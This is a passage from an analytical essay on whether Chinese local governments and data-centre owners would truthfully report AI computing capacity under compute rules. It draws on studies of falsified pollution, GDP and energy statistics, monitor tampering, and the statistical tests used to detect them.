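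Zhou's evidence, mostly fieldwork in townships and counties plus press reports, shows convincingly how collusion works but not how common it is. O'Brien (2010) accepted most of the account in *How Authoritarian Rule Works*, a reply published alongside the article, but questioned whether it describes a failure. He argued that Beijing issues more instructions than anyone could carry out and expects only some of them to take effect. In his view, Beijing's periodic crackdowns are meant to keep collusion within limits, and ending it might not be desirable because some of it helps officials get their work done.

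That may be a sensible way to regulate food safety, where nine honest restaurants in ten is a lot better than five. It suits compute rules much less well, because a single undeclared cluster of 32,000 chips could be the entire violation the rules are meant to prevent.

### Many offices, none in charge

Even if every official were honest, Beijing might have trouble assembling what its own agencies know. Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg proposed in 1988 that authority in China is concentrated at the very top and fragmented below it, an arrangement now known as "fragmented authoritarianism". Lieberthal restated the argument in his introduction to *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China* (Lieberthal and Lampton, 1992). A project often needs the agreement of several bodies that cannot give each other orders, so they bargain. In the 1980s, many local governments also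 had money from outside the central budget, which made them less sensitive to demands from above. *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0* (Mertha, 2009) argues that the agencies and regions that enforce a central policy change it to suit their own goals.

A compute register would involve at least the data bureaus, communications administrations, planning offices, customs and grid companies. The grid company may know that a warehouse draws 45 megawatts, and customs may know that a crate of servers went to the same district. If nobody connects these two facts, c stays low even though the evidence exists.

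Fragmentation can also expose information. Mertha studied disputes over hydropower in which journalists, campaign groups and officials with little connection to a project changed the policy. Officials in a seismological bureau could warn about the geology of a dam site without much fear of reprisal, because geology was their job. For compute, r could rise in a similar way if, for example, a power bureau had its own reasons to question an unexplained load. Help from the public is less likely. In one of Mertha's cases, opponents of a dam could appeal to people's wish to protect a 2,000-year-old irrigation system at Dujiangyan, but residents have no obvious way to tell an undeclared cluster from any other data centre.

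Lieberthal was careful not to overstate how widely the model applied. It rested mostly on interviews in the economic bureaucracy, one of six groups of agencies he distinguished, and researchers had almost no access to the security services or to territorial Party secretaries. Bargaining of this kind would be likely if Beijing treated compute as an industrial matter, but the model would be a weaker guide if Beijing gave the register to the security services. Lieberthal also did not present top leaders as helpless.

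### Overstated or understated

These arguments explain why a report might be false but not whether the number would be too high or too low. That depends on what the number is used for. Suppose a computing centre has a true capacity of K exaflops and local officials report R. Each reported exaflops brings them a gain of g in status or subsidy and a cost of h through limits, paperwork or unwelcome attention. Lying is risky, and the risk grows faster than the lie, so let its expected cost be ½k(R − K)². The officials do best by reporting

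R = K + (g − h)/k

Local officials overstate computing capacity when g is larger than h and understate it when g is smaller. The misstatement shrinks as k rises, and k is large when Beijing has invoices or power readings to compare with the report. If a centre has 10 exaflops and g is 3, h is 1 and k is 1, officials report 12. If a new rule then raises h to 5, they report 8, although the centre's capacity has not changed. With k at 4, the two reports would be 10.5 and 9.5.

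Local officials currently have more reasons to overstate computing capacity than to understate it. Capacity attracts investors and praise, and Beijing has a national target to reach. Officials have similar reasons to exaggerate how much of the capacity is used and what share of the chips is Chinese. The main exception is unlicensed American chips, which their owners would rather not report.

A compute rule with real consequences would reverse some of this. Owners of large clusters would want to report less capacity than they have, especially just above a threshold, where a small lie removes the whole duty. If the threshold were 100 exaflops, an owner with 105 could escape the duty by reporting 99, while one with 300 would have to tell a far bigger lie. A centre with half an exaflops would be unaffected and would probably go on exaggerating. The provincial total could then look right even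 with a cluster of a few exaflops hidden, because many small centres had together overstated their capacity by the same amount.

The switch also makes earlier figures a poor baseline. If Beijing compared declarations under a new rule with figures collected earlier for industrial promotion, it would see a drop, but couldn't tell how much came from past exaggeration and how much from new concealment. Collecting subsidy applications and safety declarations at the same time would be more useful. If a city claimed 12 exaflops in its subsidy application and 8 in its safety declaration, an auditor could notice the contradiction without visiting the site, but only if the two offices shared their files.

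### When Beijing gets its way

A serious argument against this pessimism is that Beijing gets what it wants when it wants it badly enough. O'Brien cites Edin's *State Capacity and Local Agent Control in China* (2003) for the view that higher levels push local officials only on priority tasks and give them little reason to complete the others. On that view, an ignored instruction is weak evidence that Beijing lacks power, because Beijing may never have insisted on it. FPRI (2024), an American foreign-policy institute, reports that most scholars think the way officials are evaluated best explains their behaviour, including when they disregard central policy.

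For example, China's environmental law was notoriously weak and remained so between 2006 and 2010, according to Alex Wang's *The Search for Sustainable Legitimacy* (2013). Instead of strengthening the law, the leadership added high-priority numerical environmental targets to officials' evaluations. Officials then invested heavily in pollution control and forced thousands of outdated plants and production lines to shut down.

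Poverty relief went through a similar change under Xi. In *Reassessing the Performance Evaluation System in the Xi Jinping Era*, Zhen Wang (2018) describes meeting officials who paid lip service to the subject at banquets. When she returned in June 2016 and telephoned one of them for an interview, he was stationed in a village four hours' drive from the city. Scholars traditionally sorted targets into soft, hard and veto targets, but Wang argues that this fixed ranking no longer explains how officials behave under Xi. Officials may later have to act on an issue they can safely ignore today.

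But making a target a top priority doesn't guarantee accurate reports. The one-child policy was among the top three items in officials' evaluations, and *The Limits of Meritocracy* (Suárez Serrato, Wang and Zhang, 2016) compared mayors' reports on it with later census data. Reporting a population growth rate lower by one person per thousand raised a mayor's probability of promotion by 13%, about as much as a 10% increase in GDP. Performance measured from the census didn't predict promotion. The researchers concluded that provincial leaders meant to promote the most capable mayors but couldn't check the figures in time, and so ended up promoting more or less at random.

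I think the closures and the false birth figures are compatible because they involve different kinds of obedience. An outsider can confirm that a plant has shut, but reporting a birth rate or a complete list of clusters produces only paperwork. If Beijing knew about an undeclared cluster and cared, it could very probably get the machines switched off, but political will helps much less with finding out that the cluster exists.

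To make enforcing compute rules an overriding priority, Beijing would have to evaluate city and provincial Party secretaries on it, with consequences large enough to outweigh a lost investment, and keep checking after the first campaign. It would also have to reconcile the rules with its own plans, which require the same officials to help more than triple national computing capacity by 2030. A serious AI accident might persuade the leadership to do this, as might fear that unregistered clusters were serving foreign customers or threatening the Party's control. A treaty with Washington would probably be a weaker motive by itself, because a breach embarrasses Beijing only if foreigners discover it.

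The form of the target would matter as much as its weight. A veto for any undeclared cluster found in a city would raise J and give officials more reason to conceal clusters. Beijing could instead spare officials who report a cluster themselves and harshly punish only those who conceal one. Officials might then protect a cluster for years and report it the week before an inspection, so the amnesty would need a deadline, such as 30 days after the cluster first draws power. To enforce the deadline, Beijing would need a record of that date from a source other than the city government.

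## Statistical tests of pollution reports

Beijing has tried before to get records that don't pass through city governments, most thoroughly for air pollution. It first relied on figures that cities compiled. It then installed automatic monitors, which send readings to Beijing without local officials entering them, and later took their maintenance away from the cities. Economists have tested the data from each stage. They can't observe tampering, so they look for patterns that would be unlikely in unaltered data, or compare the data with a measurement that local officials don't control.

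### Too many days just below the cutoff

In the 2000s, a Chinese city's environmental grade depended partly on its number of "blue-sky days", when an official air pollution index stayed below 100. From 2006 to 2010, a city with more than 85% blue-sky days in a year got all 20 points for air quality, and one with less than 30% got none. Between those limits, each extra day added about a tenth of a point. The index was based on the worst of three pollutants, usually PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across), for which the cutoff was a daily average of 150 micrograms per cubic metre. A city that measured 152 could gain a blue-sky day by reporting 149, a difference too small to see by looking at the sky.

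Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, obtained confidential daily concentrations for 113 cities from 2001 to 2010 and looked for this kind of rounding down. Their test, which the economist Justin McCrary had devised for other purposes, compares how common readings are immediately on either side of the cutoff:

θ = ln f⁺ − ln f⁻

Here f⁺ is the density of readings just above 150 and f⁻ the density just below. If readings are reported honestly, θ should be about zero, because a city can't control its traffic, factories and weather precisely enough to aim for 149. If readings just below the cutoff were one and a half times as common as readings just above it, θ would be −0.41. A city that closes factories for a few weeks to reach its target will have more days below 150, but those days should be spread over a range of readings, with no sudden step at the cutoff.

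The confidential data mattered because the density of published index values can jump at 100 even when the readings are honest. For sulphur dioxide, the formula that converts concentrations into index points changes slope at 100, so honest readings would be three times as dense just above 100 as just below. That jump could hide a good deal of cheating that moves readings from just above 100 to just below.

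The test flagged 61 cities for PM10, or 55% of the sample, including Beijing, Tianjin and Chongqing but not Shanghai. It would have flagged about six by chance alone. When Ghanem and Zhang moved the cutoff to 100 or 200 micrograms, where a city had nothing to gain, the breaks almost entirely disappeared. The test also flagged 26 cities for sulphur dioxide, which is harder to interpret because sulphur dioxide accounted for less than a tenth of the days that missed the cutoff. Either some cities altered figures that rarely affected whether a day met the cutoff, or the test raises more false alarms than it should.

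To find out when cities cheated, Ghanem and Zhang also compared the index values of 13 pairs of neighbouring cities in the same provinces on days with similar weather. They used visibility as a stand-in for true pollution, since weather-station staff had no reason to falsify it. Nine pairs showed suspicious differences, mostly on clear days with little wind, when a false report would have been hardest to spot. The comparison rests on the strong assumption that the same visibility and weather imply the same pollution in both cities.

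Neither test measures how much a city falsified its data. The cutoff test also misses any cheating that doesn't create a step, so a city that subtracted 50 micrograms from every reading would pass. Discarding the most polluted hours might not show up either. The rules made it easy to discard them, because a daily PM10 average needed only 12 valid hours and staff could blame the missing ones on faulty equipment.

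### When the monitors became automatic

If a city subtracts the same amount from its pollution readings every day, its reported pollution will jump when it stops. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem*, looked for such a jump when cities switched to automatic monitoring. They searched news reports for the exact date of the switch in 123 cities and compared reported PM10 just before and just after it at 654 stations, treating each station as a separate experiment. Reported PM10 rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher.

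Why would that indicate earlier underreporting? Let T be the true pollution, m the amount officials had been taking off, and e any difference in how the new equipment reads the same air. The report before the switch is T − m and the report afterwards is T + e, so the jump is

J = ΔT + e + m

where ΔT is the change in true pollution between the two readings. In a single city, ΔT could easily explain the whole jump, since a change in the wind can move pollution by a third within days. It is a much less likely explanation across many cities with different switching dates, because some would have switched as the air was getting worse and others as it was getting better. The argument would fail if most cities had switched just as winter heating began, so it matters that the comparison stays close to each date and allows for the season.

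The two remaining explanations for the jump in readings are the change of equipment and local dishonesty before it. New monitors might read higher than the old ones or stand in dirtier places, which would produce a jump even where officials had reported honestly. *Automating air pollution monitoring* (American Economic Association, 2022) estimated a rise in more than 70% of cities, statistically significant on its own in 33 of them, and no rise in the rest. An equipment effect shared by all the new monitors should have raised readings nearly everywhere, so the uneven pattern fits local dishonesty better, although estimates for single cities are noisy. Running old and new instruments side by side for a few weeks would have been the clearest way to separate the two explanations.

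If e was small, the earlier figures had been about 26% too low on average (1 − 1/1.35). The true gap could be larger, since the calculation assumes that nobody was interfering with the new monitors. Online searches for masks and air filters also rose after the switch, which suggests that residents had been taking too few precautions. The rise is weak evidence about who had lied, because people respond to the published figure whatever its cause.

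### Measuring from outside

The United States has measured air pollution in China independently of the Chinese government. Its embassy in Beijing began publishing fine-particle readings in 2008, and some consulates also had monitors. RT Magazine's *Local Monitoring Stations Under-Report Air Pollution in China* describes a comparison of these monitors with local government stations in five large cities, which found statistically significant differences. Some of the difference could come from the monitors' locations rather than false reporting, because air quality varies within a city.

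Satellites cover far more places. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) used them to check coal plants' own instruments. Many Chinese plants have automatic sensors in their chimneys that record sulphur dioxide every hour and upload the results to a public website. On 1 July 2014, the legal limit for existing plants fell from 400 milligrams per cubic metre to 200 in most of the country, and to 50 in heavily polluted, densely populated "key regions". At 256 plants in Guangdong, Hubei, Shandong and Shanghai, the concentrations reported by the sensors fell by about 13% on average after the new limits took effect.

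A satellite measures all the sulphur dioxide above an area, whatever its source. For the comparison, the researchers therefore kept only 35 plants that made up at least half of the coal power capacity within 35 kilometres. The table converts their estimates, which are on a logarithmic scale, into ordinary percentages. (The largest one, a reported fall of 40%, appears in the paper as 51%.)

| Isolated plants in | New limit (mg/m³) | Change in plants' own readings | Change in satellite readings |
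|---|---|---|---|
| Other regions | 200 | −28% | −19% |
| Key regions | 50 | −40% | none |

Outside the key regions, the plants' reports and the satellite readings roughly agree. Among plants there with at least 70% of the surrounding capacity, the two show almost identical falls in pollution. In the key regions, where compliance was hardest, the plants reported the biggest improvement, but the satellite readings didn't change.

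The key-region result rests on only 190 monthly observations, probably from just seven or eight plants, and the margin of error allows for a real fall of up to about 17%. But if the satellite had detected the same share of the reported fall as it did elsewhere, its readings should have dropped by more than a quarter, so the mismatch is probably not just noise.

Instead of falsifying data, plants may have moved production to boilers that had no sensor, in which case every number they uploaded could have been true. Karplus and colleagues found no rise in emissions from nearby factories that could have cancelled out the plants' improvement. They also found that key-region plants often reported much better compliance after gaps in their data, which lasted 19 days on average. Penalties for false data had historically been lower than penalties for exceeding the limit.

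Still, the plants reported many violations. In the key regions, their own sensors showed that the share of hours meeting the standard dropped from 100% to around 50% after the deadline. Any falsification was therefore partial or limited to some plants.

### Cleaning up near the monitor

Officials who can't falsify a reading can still improve it by reducing pollution only where the monitor will detect it. Rivers are a good place to study this because a water monitor detects pollution only from upstream. *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2020) compared factories on either side of 161 monitoring stations between 2000 and 2007. Engineers had mostly chosen the sites for the river's depth, speed and width, before the readings were politically important, so factories just upstream should have been similar to those just downstream.

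In 2003, Beijing began linking water readings to officials' promotion, and a gap opened up between factories just upstream of the monitors and those just downstream. Over the whole period, polluting factories just upstream released at least 57% less organic pollution than their downstream neighbours. They were also at least 24% less productive, making less from the same labour and equipment, mainly because they had spent money on cleaning up. Factories in non-polluting industries showed no productivity gap. The effect was limited to about five kilometres upstream, since pollution from farther away mostly disperses before it reaches the monitor. Upstream factories paid more in pollution fees even though they polluted less.

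The factories reported their own emissions, but they had little reason to lie because the law barred regulators from using that survey to punish anyone. The productivity gap is somewhat less certain because, although it was large in the raw comparison, it became statistically significant only after He and colleagues allowed for differences between industries and between stations.

The gap was especially large at automatic stations. Guojun He and colleagues take this as a sign that officials had been altering the readings at manual ones. Once officials could no longer do that, they had to make factories clean up, and they chose the factories whose pollution would reach the monitor.

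Air monitors have had a similar but smaller effect. *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* (2024) uses satellite data and finds that local governments concentrated on areas near automatic monitors, where pollution fell by 3.2% compared with places farther away.

Automatic monitoring is still useful, since a real but uneven clean-up is better than one invented by a clerk. *Informed Enforcement* (Axbard and Deng, 2024) found that real-time air monitors increased enforcement against polluting firms, improved its targeting and reduced pollution overall. The effects were stronger where officials had less room to manipulate the data.

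### Cotton in the sampler

Some officials in Xi'an, a large city in north-western China, tampered with the monitoring equipment itself. In February 2016 an automatic air monitor in the city's Chang'an district was moved to the roof of a university building. Li Sen, who headed the district's monitoring unit, used the move to get the key and memorise the password, according to a summary of the court judgment on InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental law. Li and his subordinates then went in and stuffed cotton into the air intake, so that fewer particles reached the sensor.

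Li and his subordinates tampered with the equipment 28 times in about a month, according to Caixin's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi’an Air Pollution Readings* (2018). Li told the court that the head of the district's environmental bureau had ordered them "to do whatever it takes to push down pollution readings". Two of the subordinates later deleted surveillance footage. In another Xi'an district, an official carried sampling devices out of the cameras' view before putting cotton in them.

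The monitor worked automatically and sent its readings to Beijing every hour, and the ministry had hired a company from Wuhan to maintain it. Nobody altered the readings after the monitor recorded them, and they were accurate for the air that came through the cotton.

The central government noticed because the readings were implausible. Between 7 and 10 p.m. on 5 March, the Chang'an monitor's PM10 reading fell by 41% while readings at nearby stations rose by an average of 14%. The next afternoon, it more than doubled within an hour while the others barely changed. The monitor in the second district had shown 15 micrograms of fine particles when other sites in that district showed more than four times as much. In June 2017, courts sent seven people from the two districts to prison for 15 to 22 months.

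By then China's top court and prosecutors had made tampering with pollution monitors a specific criminal offence, as Caixin's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017) reported. But in 2018 Beijing's monitoring centre spotted odd readings from Linfen, a city in the coal province of Shanxi, and inspectors found that someone had tampered with six stations. A court sentenced five people, including the city's former environment chief, to up to two years in prison and 11 others to short-term detention, China Daily reported.

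These cases show that Beijing can catch clumsy tampering, but not how much careful tampering it misses. If an official had lowered the readings at every station in a city by a few per cent, no station would have stood out from its neighbours.

### Doing business with the monitor's operator

In response to local interference, China's environment ministry hired six private companies to run nearly all its air monitoring stations from 2016. It divided the country into 12 lots and gave each company two, usually spread over several provinces, so that no operator would become too close to local officials. The ministry also paid the operators itself. The company in Chang'an was working under this kind of contract, but officials there still got into the station without its knowledge.

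The six companies also sold monitoring equipment and services, which city and county governments bought for their own additional stations. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2025), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found evidence that after the reform, cities began to favour the company that ran their national monitors. The chance that a city would give that company a contract in a given quarter rose by 16.6 percentage points relative to the other five companies, from 12.5%. These figures cover only cities and companies that did business at least once between 2015 and 2018.

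After a city signed such a contract, pollution reported by its national monitors fell by between 3.3% and 5%, depending on the measure. Satellite estimates for the same places showed no change. Environmental penalties against factories within 15 kilometres of a monitor also dropped, compared with factories 30 to 45 kilometres away. This is the opposite of what He and colleagues found on rivers. It makes sense if the readings had become easier to influence, because a city with a friendly operator would no longer need to be strict with the factories beside the monitor.

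The evidence is circumstantial because Fisman and colleagues don't show an operator changing a reading in return for an order. Cities that signed these contracts were also more polluted to begin with. Satellite estimates follow ground readings only loosely, and a real improvement of 3% might be hard to detect from orbit. But a real improvement is difficult to reconcile with fewer penalties near the monitors.

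Only city leaders young enough to expect another promotion gave their operators more business. Guojun He and colleagues likewise found that the upstream clean-up came mainly from cities whose leaders had promotion prospects. Landry and Wiebe found that economic growth may do little for a mayor's career, but ambitious mayors seem to act as though their pollution readings affect their chances of promotion.

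The 3% to 5% is much smaller than the 35% jump that came with automation. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the smaller one covers only changes after a contract and leaves out any tampering already under way. Even so, removing the clerk appears to have eliminated far more false reporting than officials later reintroduced through the operators.

### From air to compute

Automation could improve compute reporting in the same way if meters or software sent chip counts and rates of use straight to Beijing. A city data bureau could then no longer halve the number it reports. But local people would still decide what the meters cover. An operator could connect the hall it has declared and leave out the one next door, much as a power plant can run a boiler that has no sensor. The company that maintains the meters might also have a conflict of interest, if it hopes to sell the city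 its next computing centre.

Beijing would find tampering harder to detect at data centres than at air monitors. Air spreads, so neighbouring monitors should give similar readings, and the Xi'an officials who put cotton in air samplers were exposed when theirs didn't. Usage can differ widely between neighbouring data centres because one may be full while the other waits for customers. A sudden drop at one of them could mean tampering, a finished training run or a lost contract.

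Outside measurements would help verify only some of the facts that compute rules require. Anyone with an instrument can sample polluted air, and a satellite can measure a plant's sulphur dioxide without the owner's consent. A building and its electricity supply also leave traces that outsiders can compare with a declaration, but these traces mostly don't show what the chips are computing. A large cluster could draw about the same power whether it was training one very large model or answering questions from millions of users. A version of the satellite test might therefore reveal an undeclared facility, but it would help little with know-your-customer checks or identifying a training run.

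The cutoff test would work badly for declarations of cluster size. It relies on cities being unable to control their pollution exactly, but a company can decide to buy 99 exaflops of chips because the reporting duty starts at 100. Even if many declarations fell just under the threshold, they might all be truthful. There would also be too few declarations to test, since China has perhaps a few dozen very large clusters, whereas Ghanem and Zhang had up to ten years of daily readings for each city.

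Rates of use look more promising, because they fluctuate with demand and thousands of centres could report them every month. Beijing's target is 60%, so if many centres reported 61% and hardly any reported 59%, there would be reason to check their records, although some operators could have truly reached 61% by running pointless jobs. Beijing could learn more by switching centres to automatic reporting on staggered dates. If reported use dropped on the day each centre switched, the industry ministry's national average would look doubtful. The same comparison would be much weaker for chip counts, because a single delivery can really add thousands of chips to a centre within a week.

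## Statistical tests of output and energy reports

Statisticians calculate a province's economic output by adding up what companies and local offices report, because no monitor can measure it directly. Economists who doubt the total compare it with something that should rise and fall with output but that local officials have less reason to exaggerate, such as electricity use or tax payments. A compute register will probably resemble output statistics more than air monitor readings, because most of its entries will be what owners write on a form.

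Nian (2023), in *Curbing Bureaucratic Information Manipulation*, considers such manipulation particularly severe in China. Beijing has few other sources of information, such as critical media or protests, to check local leaders' reports of gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of output.

### Output and electricity

Li Keqiang, who later became premier, ran the north-eastern province of Liaoning in the mid-2000s and didn't trust its GDP figures. A leaked American embassy cable described him as smiling about the "man-made" figures, according to Good Authority's *Here’s why it matters that China is admitting that its statistics are unreliable*. Li looked at electricity use, rail freight and bank loans instead. Railways charge by weight and banks charge interest, so inventing freight or loans costs somebody money.

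Li's first indicator gives a simple test. For each province and year, take

D = growth in GDP − growth in electricity use

A high D does not by itself prove misreporting. Steelworks use far more electricity per yuan of output than software companies, so D rises in any province that moves from steel to software. But if the reports are accurate, there is no obvious reason for D to change with the political calendar.

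Between 2000 and 2009, D across 30 provinces was about one percentage point higher in years when the Party secretary or governor changed, after allowing for industrial growth, income and the share of services. Quarterly figures for 2001 to 2008 show an increase of between 1 and 1.5 points. The upper estimate is enough to turn a middling growth rate of 10% into a leading 11.5%. In the year after a change, D was almost 2.5 points lower on average. Departing leaders may have inflated their final figures, and their successors may have preferred to start from a low base.

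Before a handover, leaders could also have spent real money on things that need little electricity. The pattern remains after separate allowances for services and construction, so this is probably not the whole explanation. However, the test can't detect steady exaggeration. A province that adds two points to its growth every year will have the same inflated D whether or not its leaders change.

Growth rates also bunch around official targets. Good Authority describes a sharp jump in the number of provinces at the target, with very few reporting growth below it and many just above. Ghanem and Zhang found a similar jump in pollution readings, but the jump in growth rates is weaker evidence of cheating, because a governor who is short of the target can raise actual growth late in the year by approving more construction.

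Officials can also falsify electricity figures, as they did in the city of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province to hide cryptocurrency mining. The test works best when nobody expects an outsider to use the second figure.

### Growth rebuilt from tax payments

For years, the output figures published by China's provinces did not add up to national GDP. *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) found that the provincial total was 4% to 6% below national GDP in the mid-1990s, overtook it in 2003 and stayed about 5% above it after 2006. The National Bureau of Statistics was evidently adjusting the provinces' figures downward. It didn't publish corrected figures for each province, perhaps to avoid confronting powerful local leaders.

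After 2003, the whole gap came from industry. On the spending side, it came from investment. By 2016, the provinces' combined investment figures exceeded the national figure by about 13% of GDP. Local governments compiled investment data from project reports that nobody audited, and there was no penalty for errors. Because their investment figures were too large for their reported output, they made their accounts balance by reporting large net purchases from other places, though they had no data for these purchases. Household consumption data, which came from family surveys, showed almost no gap.

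Wei Chen and colleagues used value-added tax receipts to check whether the national bureau had lowered the provinces' figures enough. China charged this tax on nearly all industrial goods, mostly at 17%. Until 2016, three-quarters of the revenue went to the central government, so a local government that exaggerated its receipts would have had to hand over real money. A computer network also compared sellers' invoices with buyers'. If enforcement doesn't weaken, tax receipts from industry should grow at about the same rate as industrial output.

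From 2009 to 2016, they grew by about 5.3% a year, while official industrial output grew 3.4 points faster. Industry made up about a third of the economy, so the correction to total growth is

3.4 × 1/3 ≈ 1.1 percentage points a year

Wholesale and retail trade showed a similar mismatch. Wei Chen and colleagues also lowered their estimate of construction, because if output is lower while consumption and exports are unchanged, investment must also be lower. The table shows average growth for 2010 to 2016, not adjusted for inflation.

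| Version | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Official | 11.50% |
| Industry corrected | 10.37% |
| Industry and trade corrected | 9.96% |
| Industry, trade and construction corrected | 9.65% |

The paper's headline estimate that official growth was about 1.8 percentage points too high comes from the last row. By 2016, official inflation-adjusted GDP was about 13% above the paper's estimate.

They then used a second method, estimating from provincial data before 2008, when they thought exaggeration was milder, how industrial output related to night-time lights seen from satellites, electricity use, rail freight, foreign trade and national tax revenue. They used that relationship to predict output in later years. Both methods tended to pick out the same provinces, with a correlation of 0.64.

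The economist David Dollar, in a comment published with the paper, pointed out that the methods give different estimates of the overstatement. Without the lights and tax data, the estimate from the second method is only 0.62 points a year. Nearly all the difference comes from 2010 and 2011, when growth was overstated by 3.3 points a year according to the tax method and slightly understated according to the other. Dollar suspected that changes in tax policy explained the gap. Beijing had removed tax exemptions for many exports in the mid-2000s and restored them during the financial crisis, so exports could recover for several years without bringing in more tax. For 2012 to 2016 the estimates are 1.3 and 1.0 points, and Dollar accepted an overstatement of about one point as robust.

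Researchers disagree even on whether official figures overstate or understate growth. In 2017, Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin used night-time lights to argue that official growth might be too low. A foreign government could attempt such tests too. *Is China Fudging Its GDP Figures?*, for example, uses data from China's trading partners, which no Chinese office compiles.

Dollar also found that the big coastal provinces of Guangdong, Zhejiang, Jiangsu and Shandong looked accurate by both methods, while ten provinces in the north-east and the interior had overstated their GDP by at least 5%. Two of the ten, Inner Mongolia and Guizhou, now contain national computing hubs. Their GDP figures are not direct evidence about their chip declarations, but a verifier with few inspectors might reasonably start there.

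Beijing may know more than the published figures contain. *Informal Institutions and Authoritarian Information Systems* (Jiang and Wallace, 2017) measures falsification as the difference between reported growth and a computed "plausible growth rate". It argues that authoritarian leaders also learn through informal channels, which can substitute for formal reports. If so, a false entry in a register doesn't necessarily fool the leadership, though a foreign government would have no access to the informal information.

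### Three admissions

Some local governments eventually admitted that their figures were false. In January 2017, Liaoning's governor said that cities and counties there had falsified fiscal data from 2011 to 2014. A year later, Inner Mongolia said that about 40% of its reported industrial output for 2016 did not exist. The Binhai district of Tianjin, a port city with the rank of a province, cut its reported 2016 GDP by a third.

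The admissions allow a rough check on the tax method. Liaoning's new GDP for 2016 was about 22% below the previous year's figure, and Inner Mongolia's for 2017 was about 11% below. Wei Chen and colleagues had estimated that the two provinces overstated their 2015 GDP by about 9% and 15%. If the admissions were accurate, the method identified the right provinces but was well off on the amounts. They may not have been, because the new figures came from the same provinces that had admitted to falsifying earlier ones.

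The timing suggests why the provinces confessed. Anti-corruption investigators had arrested leaders in Liaoning and Inner Mongolia, and the accusations included overstating GDP. The people who confessed could largely blame someone else, and a lower starting figure would make their own growth look better. Tianjin's government could not do this as easily. It accepted that Binhai's figure was wrong but said the error did not affect the city's total.

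Later revisions weakened that claim. After a national economic census, and with Beijing taking over the calculation of provincial GDP, Tianjin's figure for 2018 fell from 1.88 trillion yuan to 1.34 trillion, or by 29%. Jilin's fell by about a quarter and Shandong's by 13%. The size of Shandong's revision raises doubts about the statistical tests, because Shandong was one of the coastal provinces that had passed both.

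### The missing coal

In 2015, China published revised energy statistics going back to 2000, which showed that it had burned as much as 17% more coal a year than it had reported. The increase for 2012 was about 600 million tonnes, more than two-thirds of what the United States burned in a year. Much of the missing coal had gone to small companies and factories, which a 2013 economic census covered better than the regular reports had.

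Local officials were not obviously to blame. Provincial energy figures had added up to more than the national total for years, and the revision moved the national total towards them. The higher provincial total for coal was nearer the truth, whereas the central government had been right to adjust provincial GDP figures down, though perhaps not by enough. When central and provincial figures disagree, at least one is wrong, and the central figure can't be assumed correct.

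The error also lasted more than a decade, even though the country was trying to save energy. Coal could go uncounted without anyone hiding it, because the regular reports concentrated on large users and covered small ones poorly.

### Taking the calculation away from the provinces

Beijing's first major remedy was to let companies bypass local statisticians. From 2012, companies nationwide entered their figures directly into an online database controlled by the National Bureau of Statistics. This prevents county clerks from changing the figures before they reach the bureau, but a county government can still tell a company what to enter, and a company that depends on the county for land and permits may well comply.

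The early results were poor. In 2012 and 2013, large industrial companies reported sales that implied more output than the national figure for all of industry, small companies included. That is impossible, so the bureau must have been marking down the numbers in its own online system. Wei Chen and colleagues note that local governments could still skew the data. Unlike an automatic air monitor, online reporting still relied on people the local government could influence, with companies entering the data instead of clerks.

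From 2019, the national bureau also calculated provincial GDP, using one method for every province, so a governor can no longer simply publish a preferred number. The change also closed the 5% gap between the provincial and national totals, which had been the easiest way for outsiders to tell that someone was exaggerating. The agreement between the totals is weak evidence that they are accurate, because one office calculates both and much of the underlying data still comes from companies and local departments.

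In September 2024, an amendment to the Statistics Law made local governments legally responsible for preventing and punishing falsification and increased the fines for companies. The amendment is recent, and there is little evidence of its effect, but falsification hasn't stopped. *Just how far are China's local officials going in falsifying performance data?* (Wei, 2026) described the clearest examples yet of what Beijing was targeting in a campaign about the "correct view of political performance". More exposed cases could mean more cheating or better detection, so counting them wouldn't show whether the reforms are working.

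In a plan for the next five years, published in September 2026, the bureau promised to consolidate the central calculation of provincial GDP and to investigate more major cases, Xinhua reported. The plan names three offences: inflating figures, concealing them and refusing to report. Concealment would probably be the main concern for a compute rule. Under new rules that took effect on 1 December 2026, companies that seriously break statistics law stay on a public list for one to three years, instead of one year, according to Yicai's *国家统计局公布修订后的《统计严重失信企业信用管理办法》* (2026). They can apply to clear their records after a year, up from six months. The list names the company that reported a false figure, so it isn't much help if a mayor asked for that figure.

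### A thousand companies and their relatives

All these reforms try to make the reported numbers true. But under China's largest energy-saving programme of the 2000s, companies could meet the requirements truthfully and still undo much of the programme's effect. *Regulating Conglomerates* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how this happened.

The state planner announced the Top 1,000 programme in April 2006. It covered 1,008 companies in nine industries, including steel, chemicals and electric power. In 2004, each had used more than 180,000 tonnes of coal equivalent (the amount of coal that would supply the same energy). Together they used 670 million tonnes, or 47% of China's industrial energy. Because the planner chose companies by their past consumption, none could get off the list by shrinking. The goal was to save 100 million tonnes within five years, mainly by using energy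 more efficiently.

Beijing gave each province a target, and local governments set targets for the companies. Since efficiency is hard to measure, officials in practice gave each company a quota for energy use. Outside auditors checked the companies every year, much as hired verifiers now do for China's carbon market, and provincial leaders' evaluations depended on the results. Local officials also watched the companies closely, and enforcement was strict by Chinese standards.

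Qiaoyi Chen and colleagues compared the listed companies with somewhat smaller ones in energy-intensive industries. Beijing didn't regulate the smaller companies until after 2011, and the two groups had followed parallel trends before the programme. Afterwards, the listed companies' energy use fell by 13% to 16% relative to the others, which would be a saving of roughly 100 million tonnes a year. They met their quotas by producing less. Their output fell by 10% to 23%, depending on the calculation, and their efficiency didn't measurably improve compared with the other group.

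Some of the missing production moved to related companies. The researchers used China's company registry to find businesses that owned a listed company, were owned by one, or shared an owner with one. They counted only stakes of at least 25% and traced ownership through up to two levels. The listed companies had 2,466 related companies in the same narrow industry, about 2.45 each. After the programme began, these related companies' output rose by about 13% compared with similar companies not linked to a listed company in this way. Related companies in neighbouring industries, which couldn't make the same product, grew no faster than their own comparison group, so it is unlikely that big business groups were simply doing well at the time.

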